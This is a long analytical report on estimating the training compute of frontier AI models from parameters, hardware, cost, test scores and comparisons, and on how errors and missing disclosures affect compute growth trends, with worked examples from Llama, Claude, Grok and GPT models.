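Defining a machine as a single building would probably reduce the number of matches most. Meta reported that the cluster it used for Llama 3.1-405B occupied a single building, so its match would still count. For most of the others, an analyst would need to know how the developer distributed the work within a campus, and that information is seldom public.

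The published count may be one too high under the campus definition. If Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on several campuses, removing that run would leave 11 matches, or 44%, and reduce the runs with either kind of "Yes" from nine to eight.

Google's report describes several data centres but identifies none of them. Gemini 1.0 Ultra therefore does not meet the stricter test of confirmation, which requires the developer to have named the one machine used, regardless of how far apart the buildings were. Meta's later statement about Llama 3.1-405B had raised the possible number of strictly confirmed links to between two and five. Excluding Gemini reduces the range to between two and four.

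Defining a machine as all the hardware within a fixed distance is more practical now than it was for Pilz and colleagues, because Epoch AI's newer database gives the locations of sites and already groups nearby buildings. But this rule ignores whether sites are connected, so it would count two unconnected data centres a mile apart as one machine and split the linked Fairwater sites into two.

The definition without a distance limit fits those linked sites better, but it would make the count depend on how much of a company's network qualifies as one system. If all of Google's connected data centres qualified, Gemini 1.5 Pro would gain a match and the total would rise to 13, though the match would show only that Google trained the model on its own hardware. If Microsoft's network also qualified, and OpenAI had trained its three unmatched models there, the total would be 16. The count would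 rise in both cases without any new information about where the models were trained.

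## What knowing the hardware adds to an estimate of training compute

Some of the most precise estimates of training compute for large models use no hardware information. When an estimate does depend on the hardware, a chip count or training time is usually more useful than the cluster's name.

### Six ways to reach a figure

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It has used six methods to estimate the figures:

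| Method | What the analyst needs | Is hardware information needed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figure | A published total | No | Inflection-2 |
| Counting operations | Parameters and training tokens | No | Nemotron-4 340B |
| Hardware | Chips, peak speed, utilization and time | Yes | GPT-4 |
| Cost | Spending and the price of computation | Chip type and rental price | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
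| Test scores | Scores of models with known training compute | No | GPT-4o |
| Comparison | Estimates for related models | No | Claude Opus 4 |

A developer's own figure is the easiest to use, but few publish one, and some give only a ratio. Inflection said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25, the published figure for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 performed better than Inflection-2. The GPT-4 estimate comes from secondhand reports about hardware, so better information about that hardware would also have improved the estimate for Inflection-2.5.

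The formula for counting operations is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their network for each token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. Analysts know the inputs to this formula more often than they know the hardware. Epoch AI's database has a parameter count for 64% of its models and a chip count for 23%.

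Epoch AI estimates the training compute of models such as GPT-4o from their test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of how scores rise with compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute that it had left out of the fit, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method also tends to overestimate compute for newer models, because developers learn to get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation when they answer.

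Unlike Epoch AI, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method and recommend it to regulators. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a developer reporting to a regulator can read utilization from its own logs. The hardware method also lets the developer keep its model design and data secret, and it accounts for unusual training techniques that a simple formula would miss.

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) allow either method if the developer believes its figure is accurate within 30%. An outsider could sometimes come that close. If the chip type, number format and total chip-hours are public, and true utilization is between 30% and 50%, an analyst who assumes 40% will be wrong by at most a third. But Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the practical range for language models, and if true utilization were 20%, the analyst's estimate would be twice the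 true figure.

Hardware records can also include work that doesn't count toward a model's training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer assessing whether its model exceeds the 10^25 threshold must include the computation used to generate private training data, even data it later discarded. It may leave out failed experiments, model evaluations and the training of a "teacher" model. All of this could run on one cluster, so an outsider who knew the cluster's total chip-hours would still not know how many to count.

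### Checking Llama 3.1 405B both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to test the two main methods against each other. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives:

**6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP**

This matches the total that Meta published.

For the hardware method, Meta's description of the model, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives a training time of 30.84 million H100-hours. Nvidia lists the H100's peak as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the 16-bit format that Meta used. Meta reported utilization of 38–43%, depending on how it had arranged the work, and 41% for the arrangement with 16,384 chips and ordinary text lengths. Multiplying these gives:

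**30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.41 = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP**

The hardware estimate is 19% higher, partly because the counting formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Erben and colleagues included this work in a more detailed count and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which reduces the gap to 11%.

The rest probably comes from chip hours spent outside pretraining. Meta gives the 30.84 million hours as the total chip time required for training, so they may include the fine-tuning after pretraining, while the token count covers only pretraining. Hardware failures are a less likely explanation. They interrupted the run about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the interruptions lowered utilization by only 1%.

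The hardware-based estimate can also be the lower of the two. For Llama 2-70B, an earlier Meta model, Epoch AI calculated 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from 1.72 million hours on A100 chips, assuming 40% utilization. Counting operations gave 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the hardware-based estimate was 8% lower.

None of these calculations used the name of a cluster. For Llama 3.1 405B, the name alone could have made the estimate worse. The run's 30.84 million chip-hours on 16,384 chips is about 78 days. An analyst who knew only the cluster and this duration might have assumed that Meta used all 24,576 of the cluster's chips and calculated 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 1.8 times Meta's figure.

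The number format can cause a larger error than that. The H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so assuming the wrong format would have doubled the hardware estimate. A cluster's name doesn't reveal the format, which the developer chooses for each run.

### When only the cluster is known

Suppose that a developer publishes nothing about a model's size or data, and the public learns only that it trained the model on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. An analyst might assume that it used every chip for 90 days at 40% utilization:

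**100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 seconds = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP**

Only the chip type and cluster size are known here. The developer may have used only half the chips. Utilization could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, and leading training runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. The next table shows how much the compute estimate can vary for runs that use 50,000 to 100,000 chips and last 60 to 120 days.

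| What the analyst has confirmed | Lowest, FLOP | Highest, FLOP | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 7.7 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^26 | 6.7 |
| Utilization of 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 chips used | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^26 | 3.3 |
| 90 days | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 chips used for 90 days | 2.3 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.7 |

Confirming the number of chips removes a factor of 2 of uncertainty from the estimate, and so does confirming the duration of training. An analyst who can ask a developer only one question would therefore learn as much by asking about either.

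The full range exaggerates the uncertainty, because the lowest figure requires few chips, low utilization and a short run all at once. If the three quantities are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of results spans a factor of about 2.9. Confirming the chip count reduces this to about 2.3, a smaller gain than the table suggests.

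This is still better than Epoch AI's method based on test scores. A range that spans a factor of 2.9 means an error of at most a factor of 1.7 in either direction, while the score method's error can reach a factor of 5 within its 90% interval. The comparison is fair only if the assumed ranges are right, and for a secretive developer they are guesses.

Chip type can matter more than any of these quantities. An A100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than a third of an H100's. If an analyst knew how many chips a developer had used but not which of the two types, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3.2. The cluster's name would reveal the chip type if the cluster had only one, but the developer could give the same information by naming the chip without naming the cluster.

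### A ceiling without a floor

For a given duration, number format and utilization, a cluster's size sets a maximum for the run's compute but no minimum. The table's lower limit of 50,000 chips is an assumption. A developer could have used 10,000 for the run and kept the other 90,000 for different work.

The ceiling becomes less useful as data centers grow. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the number of runs the site could complete in one month. Using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 20 such runs come to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who knew only that a developer had trained a model there in one month couldn't tell whether it used as much compute as GPT-4 or 20 times as much.

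Developers also use their chips for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for less than half of research and development compute spending at each of the three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. An analyst who assumed that one model had used all of a developer's research capacity for a year would therefore overestimate its training compute, probably by more than a factor of 2.

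If a developer confirmed the training site, someone outside the company who could obtain the site's fuel or electricity records could use them to work out the maximum number of chips that could have run at full load. That could lower the ceiling on the estimate of training compute.

### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI gives each entry in its model database a confidence grade. It describes "Confident" entries as accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" entries within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" entries within a factor of 30 (its methods page gives the unrounded value, 31). These factors represent 90% confidence intervals, a definition Epoch AI adopted in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*.

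The factors apply in both directions, so the ranges are wide. A "Confident" estimate of 10^26 FLOP covers 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, a ninefold range. A "Speculative" one covers 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, a roughly 900-fold range. Each entry also has a single grade for training compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on the least certain recorded value. An uncertain parameter count could therefore lower the grade of an entry with a good compute estimate.

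These grades are too broad to show the benefit of confirming the chip count in the 100,000-chip example. Before the analyst confirms anything, the whole range is already within a factor of 2.6 of its midpoint, which is narrow enough for "Confident". Epoch AI would probably grade such an estimate lower, because it usually gives "Speculative" to estimates based almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported hardware and training time. Confirming the cluster would help by replacing some of those assumptions with facts, even if the calculated range hardly changed.

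Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses the labels "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative". These don't always match the labels on the methods page. GPT-4 is "low-precision" in the list but is an example of a "Speculative" estimate on the methods page.

The labels make it possible to check whether models with known clusters have better compute estimates. Twenty of the 25 runs in Pilz and colleagues' audit appear in the list:

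| Audit result | Runs in the list | High-precision | Low-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or plausible cluster | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| No cluster found | 12 | 2 | 10 |

Runs with a known cluster have better compute estimates, but most of their high-precision estimates don't depend on the hardware. Epoch AI calculated the figures for Llama 3.1-405B and Nemotron-4 340B from parameters and data, and Inflection published its own total for Inflection-2. Only the high-precision estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3 depend on hardware. The two high-precision estimates for runs without a known cluster, GLM-4 (0116) and Doubao-pro, also came from parameters and data. Developers who reveal their hardware probably also tend to reveal parameters, data, or total compute.

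A known location doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. The estimate for GPT-4 is still "low-precision" despite Microsoft's statement about Iowa. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI estimated compute from the known cost and the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out GPUs. If Mistral confirmed that it had used Leonardo, a public machine, Epoch AI would have to reconsider whether to use a commercial price.

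### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: working from cost

Epoch AI had comments from Anthropic suggesting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. It estimated the training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

An analyst can estimate training compute from cost by dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour, then multiplying by the chip's speed and utilization. If Anthropic spent $20 million to $50 million renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would have bought 10 million to 25 million chip-hours. At 30–50% utilization, those hours would provide 1.1 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

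The lower end of this range agrees with Epoch AI's, but Epoch AI's upper end is more than twice as high. Epoch AI's range must therefore allow for more spending, cheaper computation, or both. Cheaper computation is plausible because Google and Amazon may charge Anthropic less for chips they design themselves than H100s cost on the open market.

Confirming the chip type would help an analyst choose a price and a peak speed, but the cost would remain uncertain. In the H100 example, cost varies by a factor of 2.5 and utilization by 1.7, so the compute estimate still spans a factor of about 4, which is narrower than the ninefold range that Epoch AI published. To narrow the range much further, the analyst would need the number of chips and the training time, and could then ignore the cost.

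### Claude Opus 4: working by comparison

Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure it marks "speculative". Epoch AI started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had probably used between 1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Opus 4 is a larger model, so Epoch AI considered it almost certain that Anthropic had trained it on a larger scale. It suggested a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and added that the model could be comparable with others of its generation, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

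This argument does not rest on any direct measurement of Opus 4's training. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was based on test scores, with some support from a remark about its cost by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Any error in that estimate would carry over to Opus 4, and the size of the increase between the two models is also a guess.

The comparison with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 doesn't narrow the range much, because Epoch AI's figures for those two, 6.4 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^26, differ sevenfold. The estimate for Opus 4 also lies towards the top of its suggested range, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 × 10^26.

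The ends of the suggested range differ by a factor of only 4, which makes it look more precise than the 100,000-chip calculation. The "speculative" label is a better guide to what outsiders know. If the label means the same as it does in the database, the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^24 or as high as 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The upper end is hard to believe, since it is about nine times the largest known run, but without measurements of the hardware or data, outsiders can't rule out figures well beyond either end of the suggested range.

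Analysts could estimate Opus 4's training compute without relying on Claude 3.5 Sonnet if they had a confirmed number of chips, the chip type and the length of the run. Knowing only the cluster's name would help much less. For example, if Anthropic named a site that could have supplied 10^27 FLOP in the months before release, Epoch AI's entire suggested range would still be possible.

### Grok 4: working from statements about hardware

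Grok 4's training run is the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Analysts already know that xAI trained the model at its Colossus cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok-3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that the estimate is very uncertain because xAI's public statements are "often vague".

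Even when analysts know the cluster, two estimates of the compute used in the largest training run on record differ by a factor of 1.4. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 246 million H100-hours produce 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the estimated total is 5 × 10^26. To reach that total, xAI would have needed 57% utilization, which is above Epoch AI's typical range for large runs. Lower utilization would be enough if xAI did some of the training with 8-bit numbers. The chip-hours and the total may also come from separate estimates with different assumptions.

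Epoch AI also calculated a cost of $490 million and electricity use of 310 gigawatt-hours, but it derived both from the 246 million hours, so neither can be used to check that figure. Measured fuel use would be separate evidence. Colossus appears to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines during the training, so fuel records could exist, although they would cover everything the site was doing.

The size of Colossus isn't enough to determine Grok 4's training compute either. In Epoch AI's capacity table, the cluster reached 200,000 H100-equivalents on February 17, 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 on July 9. In those 142 days, the cluster could have supplied about 680 million H100-hours, almost three times the estimate for Grok 4. xAI could have used the rest for experiments, other models or customers' questions.

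xAI did give one detail about the training itself. It spent ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as it had for Grok 3, as Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported. This is only a ratio. Without the amount for Grok 3, an analyst can't calculate how much it added.

Reinforcement learning also makes the chip-hours harder to convert into operations, because chips waiting for memory do fewer operations per hour. Suppose xAI used half of the 246 million hours for pretraining at 40% utilization and half for reinforcement learning at 10%. The total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 3.5 × 10^26 if utilization were 40% throughout. An analyst would need to know how xAI divided the hours to choose between these estimates, and even a complete list of the chips at Colossus would not show that.

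### Which estimate would narrow most

Confirming the hardware would improve the training compute estimate most for Claude Opus 4, if the confirmation included the number of chips and the length of the run. It would improve the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet less, because the reported cost already limits how much compute the training could have used. A developer's statement about the cluster would add almost nothing to the estimate for Grok 4.

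| Model | Epoch AI's estimate, FLOP | Gain from the cluster's name alone | Most useful missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Small: may reveal the chip type | Chip-hours, or an exact cost and chip type |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Small: gives a ceiling | Chip type, chip count and duration |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | None: already known | Chip-hours and utilization for each stage |

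All three would improve further if their developers published a total. Parameter and token counts would be almost as useful for pretraining, but they would not cover all the work in reinforcement learning, where models generate text that the developer may never use for an update. For that stage, chip-hours may be the only practical starting point.

Eight of the 33 models in Epoch AI's list, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate of training compute. Epoch AI believes that they passed 10^25 FLOP, partly because OpenAI and Google had enough hardware for runs of that size. It can't estimate the reasoning models' compute from test scores, and their developers have not published the inputs needed to count the FLOP. Even a rough chip count and training time would allow a first numerical estimate for these models.

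## Effects on trend analyses of compute per model

A trend line fits one growth rate to many uncertain estimates of training compute. Random errors in the estimates for individual models partly cancel out in that rate, but errors that grow over time in the same direction do not.

### Fitting the line

To estimate the trend, an analyst needs only each model's release date and training compute. The analyst plots the logarithm of compute against release date, so that growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line, and fits a line by regression. If the line rises by 0.7 a year on a base-10 scale, compute is growing by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, each year.

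In 2024 Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the training compute of "frontier" models, which it defined as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. It compared a straight line with lines that bend or jump at some date, and a line that bends around 2018 fitted the data better than a straight one. It measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to each of 1,000 random samples drawn from the data.

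The growth rate depends heavily on which models and years the analyst includes:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Top 10, straight line | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Top 10, line with a bend | After 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| The same, with two AlphaGo programs added | After 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
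| Top 10 language models, line with a bend | After mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The AlphaGo programs played the board game Go, and most of their training compute went into simulating games. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred fit because they are unusual and because their training compute was very large for 2017, which makes later growth look slower.

Epoch AI also tested the trend by projecting it forward from GPT-3, which was trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If compute grew 4 times a year, it would reach 1 × 10^25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 by the release of Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for those models were 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. The projections agree well with the estimates, but neither developer had published its model's total training compute, and both estimates relied partly on what outsiders knew about the hardware.

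### Where hardware enters

The regression has no term for a host or a site, so learning which cluster trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet would change the trend line only if it changed the model's compute estimate.

Hardware therefore affects the trend through the individual estimates. In Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, 25 have a figure:

| Main basis of the figure | Models |
|---|---|
| Parameters and training data | 7 |
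| Test scores | 7 |
| Hardware, alone or with other evidence | 5 |
| Comparison with other models | 3 |
| Training cost | 2 |
| Developer's own total | 1 |

The largest runs matter most for a frontier trend, but their compute figures are among the weakest. The four largest in the list are Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth. The Grok-3 figure is based on hardware, the Opus 4 figure on comparison, and the GPT-4.5 figure on test scores. Only the Behemoth figure is based on parameters and data, and Epoch AI called it preliminary because Meta was still training the model.

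### Comparing runs with clusters

Pilz and colleagues examined whether clusters had grown fast enough to account for the growth in training runs. For each of the largest runs, they estimated the peak speed the hardware must have had by dividing training compute by the length of the run and by an assumed utilization of 40%. They did not match any run to its machine. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP over about 78 days, so it required 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is the peak speed of about 14,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, reasonably close to the 16,384 that Meta used.

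Many developers had not published how long their runs lasted, so Pilz and colleagues estimated the missing durations with a regression on the training times of the largest models. They approximated when each run began by subtracting its training time from the publication date. Epoch AI's records didn't give the number format for each run, so they used each cluster's highest peak speed among the 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats. They then compared the two trends from 2019 to 2025, using only clusters owned by companies.

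| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed required by the largest runs | 3.4× |
| Speed of the leading company clusters | 3.0× |
| Length of the largest runs | 1.4× |

The difference between 3.4 and 3.0 was not statistically significant, since chance would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time if the true rates were equal (p = 0.18). Throughout the period, the largest clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest runs required, not counting the experiments before each final run.

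These results support the view that bigger clusters and longer runs together can explain the growth in training compute. If clusters grow by a factor of 3.0 a year and run length by a factor of 1.4, compute grows by a factor of 4.2, the same as Epoch AI's growth rate for frontier models after 2018. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for just under a quarter of that growth. An analyst who ignored them would overestimate the required yearly growth in clusters as a factor of 4.2 instead of 3.0.

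The split between speed and duration is partly assumed, though. When a run's duration was missing, Pilz and colleagues estimated it with the regression, so the general trend in durations determined how much of that run's compute they attributed to time. If the developer had finished the run in half the predicted time, it would have needed hardware twice as fast.

The p-value also doesn't prove that runs and clusters grew at the same rate. If the gap between 3.4 and 3.0 were real, runs would have gained on clusters by a factor of 2.1 over six years. The gap is wider when performance is measured with 16-bit numbers alone, because the leading company clusters then grew by a factor of only 2.7 a year. Many large runs used 16-bit numbers, so the slower rate may be the fairer comparison for them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that the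 computing power behind frontier runs can outgrow the total available only by taking a larger share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely.

### Why ten to one says little about one model

The 10-to-1 ratio compares leading clusters with leading training runs, regardless of who owned them, so it does not estimate how much of their own clusters developers typically use.

Some of the ratio is due to number formats. An H100's 8-bit peak is double its 16-bit peak, so a developer that used every chip in an H100 cluster for a 16-bit run, at 40% utilization, would appear to need only half the cluster. The rest may have arisen because developers used only parts of their clusters, or because the owners of the biggest clusters were not training the biggest models. The ratio would also look too high if the records were missing a very large run, and too low if they were missing a cluster.

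Two runs with known clusters had much lower ratios. For example, Meta's RoCE cluster had 24,576 H100s with a combined 8-bit peak of 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, only 3.5 times what Llama 3.1 405B required.

For Grok-3, a ratio of ten is close to impossible. With 200,000 chips, Colossus had an 8-bit peak of about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At a tenth of the peak speed and 40% utilization, that would have taken about 330 days, but xAI released the model roughly six months after the cluster opened. An analyst who applied the industry ratio to Colossus would have greatly underestimated Grok-3's training compute.

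### Models missing from the line

The regression can't include models without a compute estimate. Leaving them out could bias the estimated trend, because developers who disclose training details may differ from those who don't.

Missing disclosures distort the estimated growth in compute per model only if the ratio between undisclosed and disclosed compute changes over time. If developers that don't disclose compute always used twice as much as those that do, a trend line fitted to the disclosed models would be too low but would show the right growth rate. The ratio has probably changed. OpenAI published the size and training data of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. If the largest recent runs are increasingly undisclosed, the trend line will underestimate recent growth.

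Missing models can also make the fitted trend in compute per model too steep. Suppose five frontier models released in one year took 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Because the regression uses logarithms, the relevant average is the geometric mean, which is 2.6 × 10^26. Without the two largest models it falls to 1.8 × 10^26, and without the two smallest it rises to 3.9 × 10^26. The second case is realistic because xAI has talked publicly about the hardware behind its very large runs, while several labs whose runs may have been smaller have revealed almost nothing.

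The total number of missing models is uncertain. Epoch AI warns in its projections of model counts above various compute thresholds that the true number of published models could easily be four times higher for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP. Coverage should be better at the frontier, where few companies can afford to compete. But a trend line for frontier models depends on few models, so each missing one affects it more.

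Analysts can partly check for bias by separating the compute totals that developers reported from those that outsiders estimated, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* does in a chart of Epoch AI's figures. If the two groups had different slopes, there would be reason to suspect a bias. The check doesn't cover models with no compute figure, because the chart leaves them out.

### Estimates that assume the answer

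Some estimates of training compute are based on the size of a cluster. Epoch AI's definitions, as reproduced by Our World in Data, list the size of a data centre that Epoch AI is tracking as one possible source for the number of chips in a "Likely" estimate. That may be the best evidence available for a given model, but the resulting estimate is not independent evidence that training compute follows cluster size.

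The problem is clearest when Pilz and colleagues compare runs with clusters. A hardware-based estimate of training compute multiplies the chips' combined peak speed by utilization and training time, and they then divide that estimate by utilization and training time. If both steps assume the same values, the result is the cluster size the analyst started with. The run would appear to fit its cluster exactly even if the developer had used only a tenth of the chips.

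GPT-4, Grok-2 and Grok-3 are the runs most exposed to this problem, since Epoch AI estimated all three from hardware. The risk is smaller where the developer or a leak gave the number of chips used in the run itself. For a stricter test, an analyst could exclude every hardware-based estimate and repeat the comparison. Epoch AI similarly recommends that analysts who study how test scores depend on compute leave out compute figures that were estimated from scores. Its database records the estimation method, so both exclusions are possible, but excluding hardware-based estimates would remove Grok-3, the largest run in the list.

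Estimates made by comparison with other models carry a milder version of the risk. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude Opus 4 partly on the compute other developers had used for models of the same generation. Such an estimate will tend to lie near the existing trend even if Anthropic departed from it.

### Drift and random error

A constant bias in compute estimates doesn't change the growth rate. If every estimate were three times too low, the trend line on a log plot would shift down and keep its slope.

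A bias that grows does change it. Suppose true training compute grows 4.2 times a year for six years, a total increase of about 5,500 times. Estimates are accurate at the start, but developers become more secretive and the estimates drift steadily until they are three times too low. The measured increase is then about 1,830 times:

**(4.2^6 ÷ 3)^(1/6) = 4.2 ÷ 3^(1/6) ≈ 3.5**

The analyst would report growth of 3.5 times a year, just outside the 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9 that Epoch AI gave for its estimate of 4.2. Bootstrapping wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every random sample comes from the same biased estimates. The same drift causes a larger error over a shorter period. Within two years, it would make growth of 4.2 times a year look like 2.4.

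The test-score method can also bias the trend line upwards, because it tends to overestimate the compute of newer models. Epoch AI declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason. The model therefore has no estimate, and missing models can bias the trend line too.

Random errors are less dangerous than a drift that affects every estimate. Epoch AI's analysis of training durations covers 42 models. If that many models were spread evenly over six years of 4.2-fold annual growth, independent errors that stayed within a factor of 3 in 90% of cases would alone give a 90% interval of about 3.8 to 4.6 for the annual growth rate. With a factor of 30 instead of 3, the interval would be about 3.1 to 5.7, still centred on the true rate. Adding models would narrow the interval but would not correct a drift that affected them all.

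Under the top-10 rule, a model is more likely to be included if its compute is overestimated and more likely to be left out if it is underestimated. Random errors can therefore raise the frontier line. If estimates have become less certain over time, the effect is larger for recent models and makes growth look a little too fast.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each whole-numbered GPT had previously used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, and OpenAI now had more hardware than ever. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that another 100-fold increase would have put GPT-5's training compute at about 10^27 FLOP.

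Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that training compute fell between the two models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stages that follow it. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could match its performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

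Epoch AI says OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, training data and spare computing power for the necessary experiments, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. Tying up so many for months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said, because OpenAI also needed them for experiments and for serving customers.

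GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's total use of compute still grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI considers it "very likely" that GPT-4.5 used more training compute than GPT-5 but says the exact numbers are uncertain. It estimated GPT-4.5's compute, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, from test scores, and its list has no entry for GPT-5. The $200 million figure is illustrative, since Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million. The tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies from test to test.

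The ranking of the two models by training compute is better supported than either model's total. In the illustration, GPT-4.5 uses about nine times as much compute as GPT-5, so the individual figures could be badly wrong without reversing the order. However, defining training compute differently might reverse it. If a larger model generated training data for GPT-5, an analyst might reasonably count some of that model's compute toward GPT-5's total, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much that would add.

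GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but an estimate based on OpenAI's growing stock of chips would have suggested an increase. An estimate of 10^27 FLOP, for example, would have been about 16 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5. In a trend analysis, it would have looked like further evidence that training compute rises with hardware.

GPT-5's true training compute might hardly have affected the frontier trend, because that trend follows the models with the most compute. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. That implies growth by a factor of less than 1.6 a year, while the compute of the largest runs was growing by a factor of about 5 a year. Models such as Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute without clearly beating the best smaller ones. It therefore matters whether a "frontier"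 trend covers the largest models or the most capable.

### The closed models of 2026

Outsiders know more about the hardware used to train GPT-6 Astra than about that of most closed models. OpenAI described the training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler, a technology writer, quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying that this was the number used for pretraining. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The text of the PC Gamer article gives the figure as 100,000 server racks, but each rack holds 72 GPUs, so Huang must have meant GPUs.

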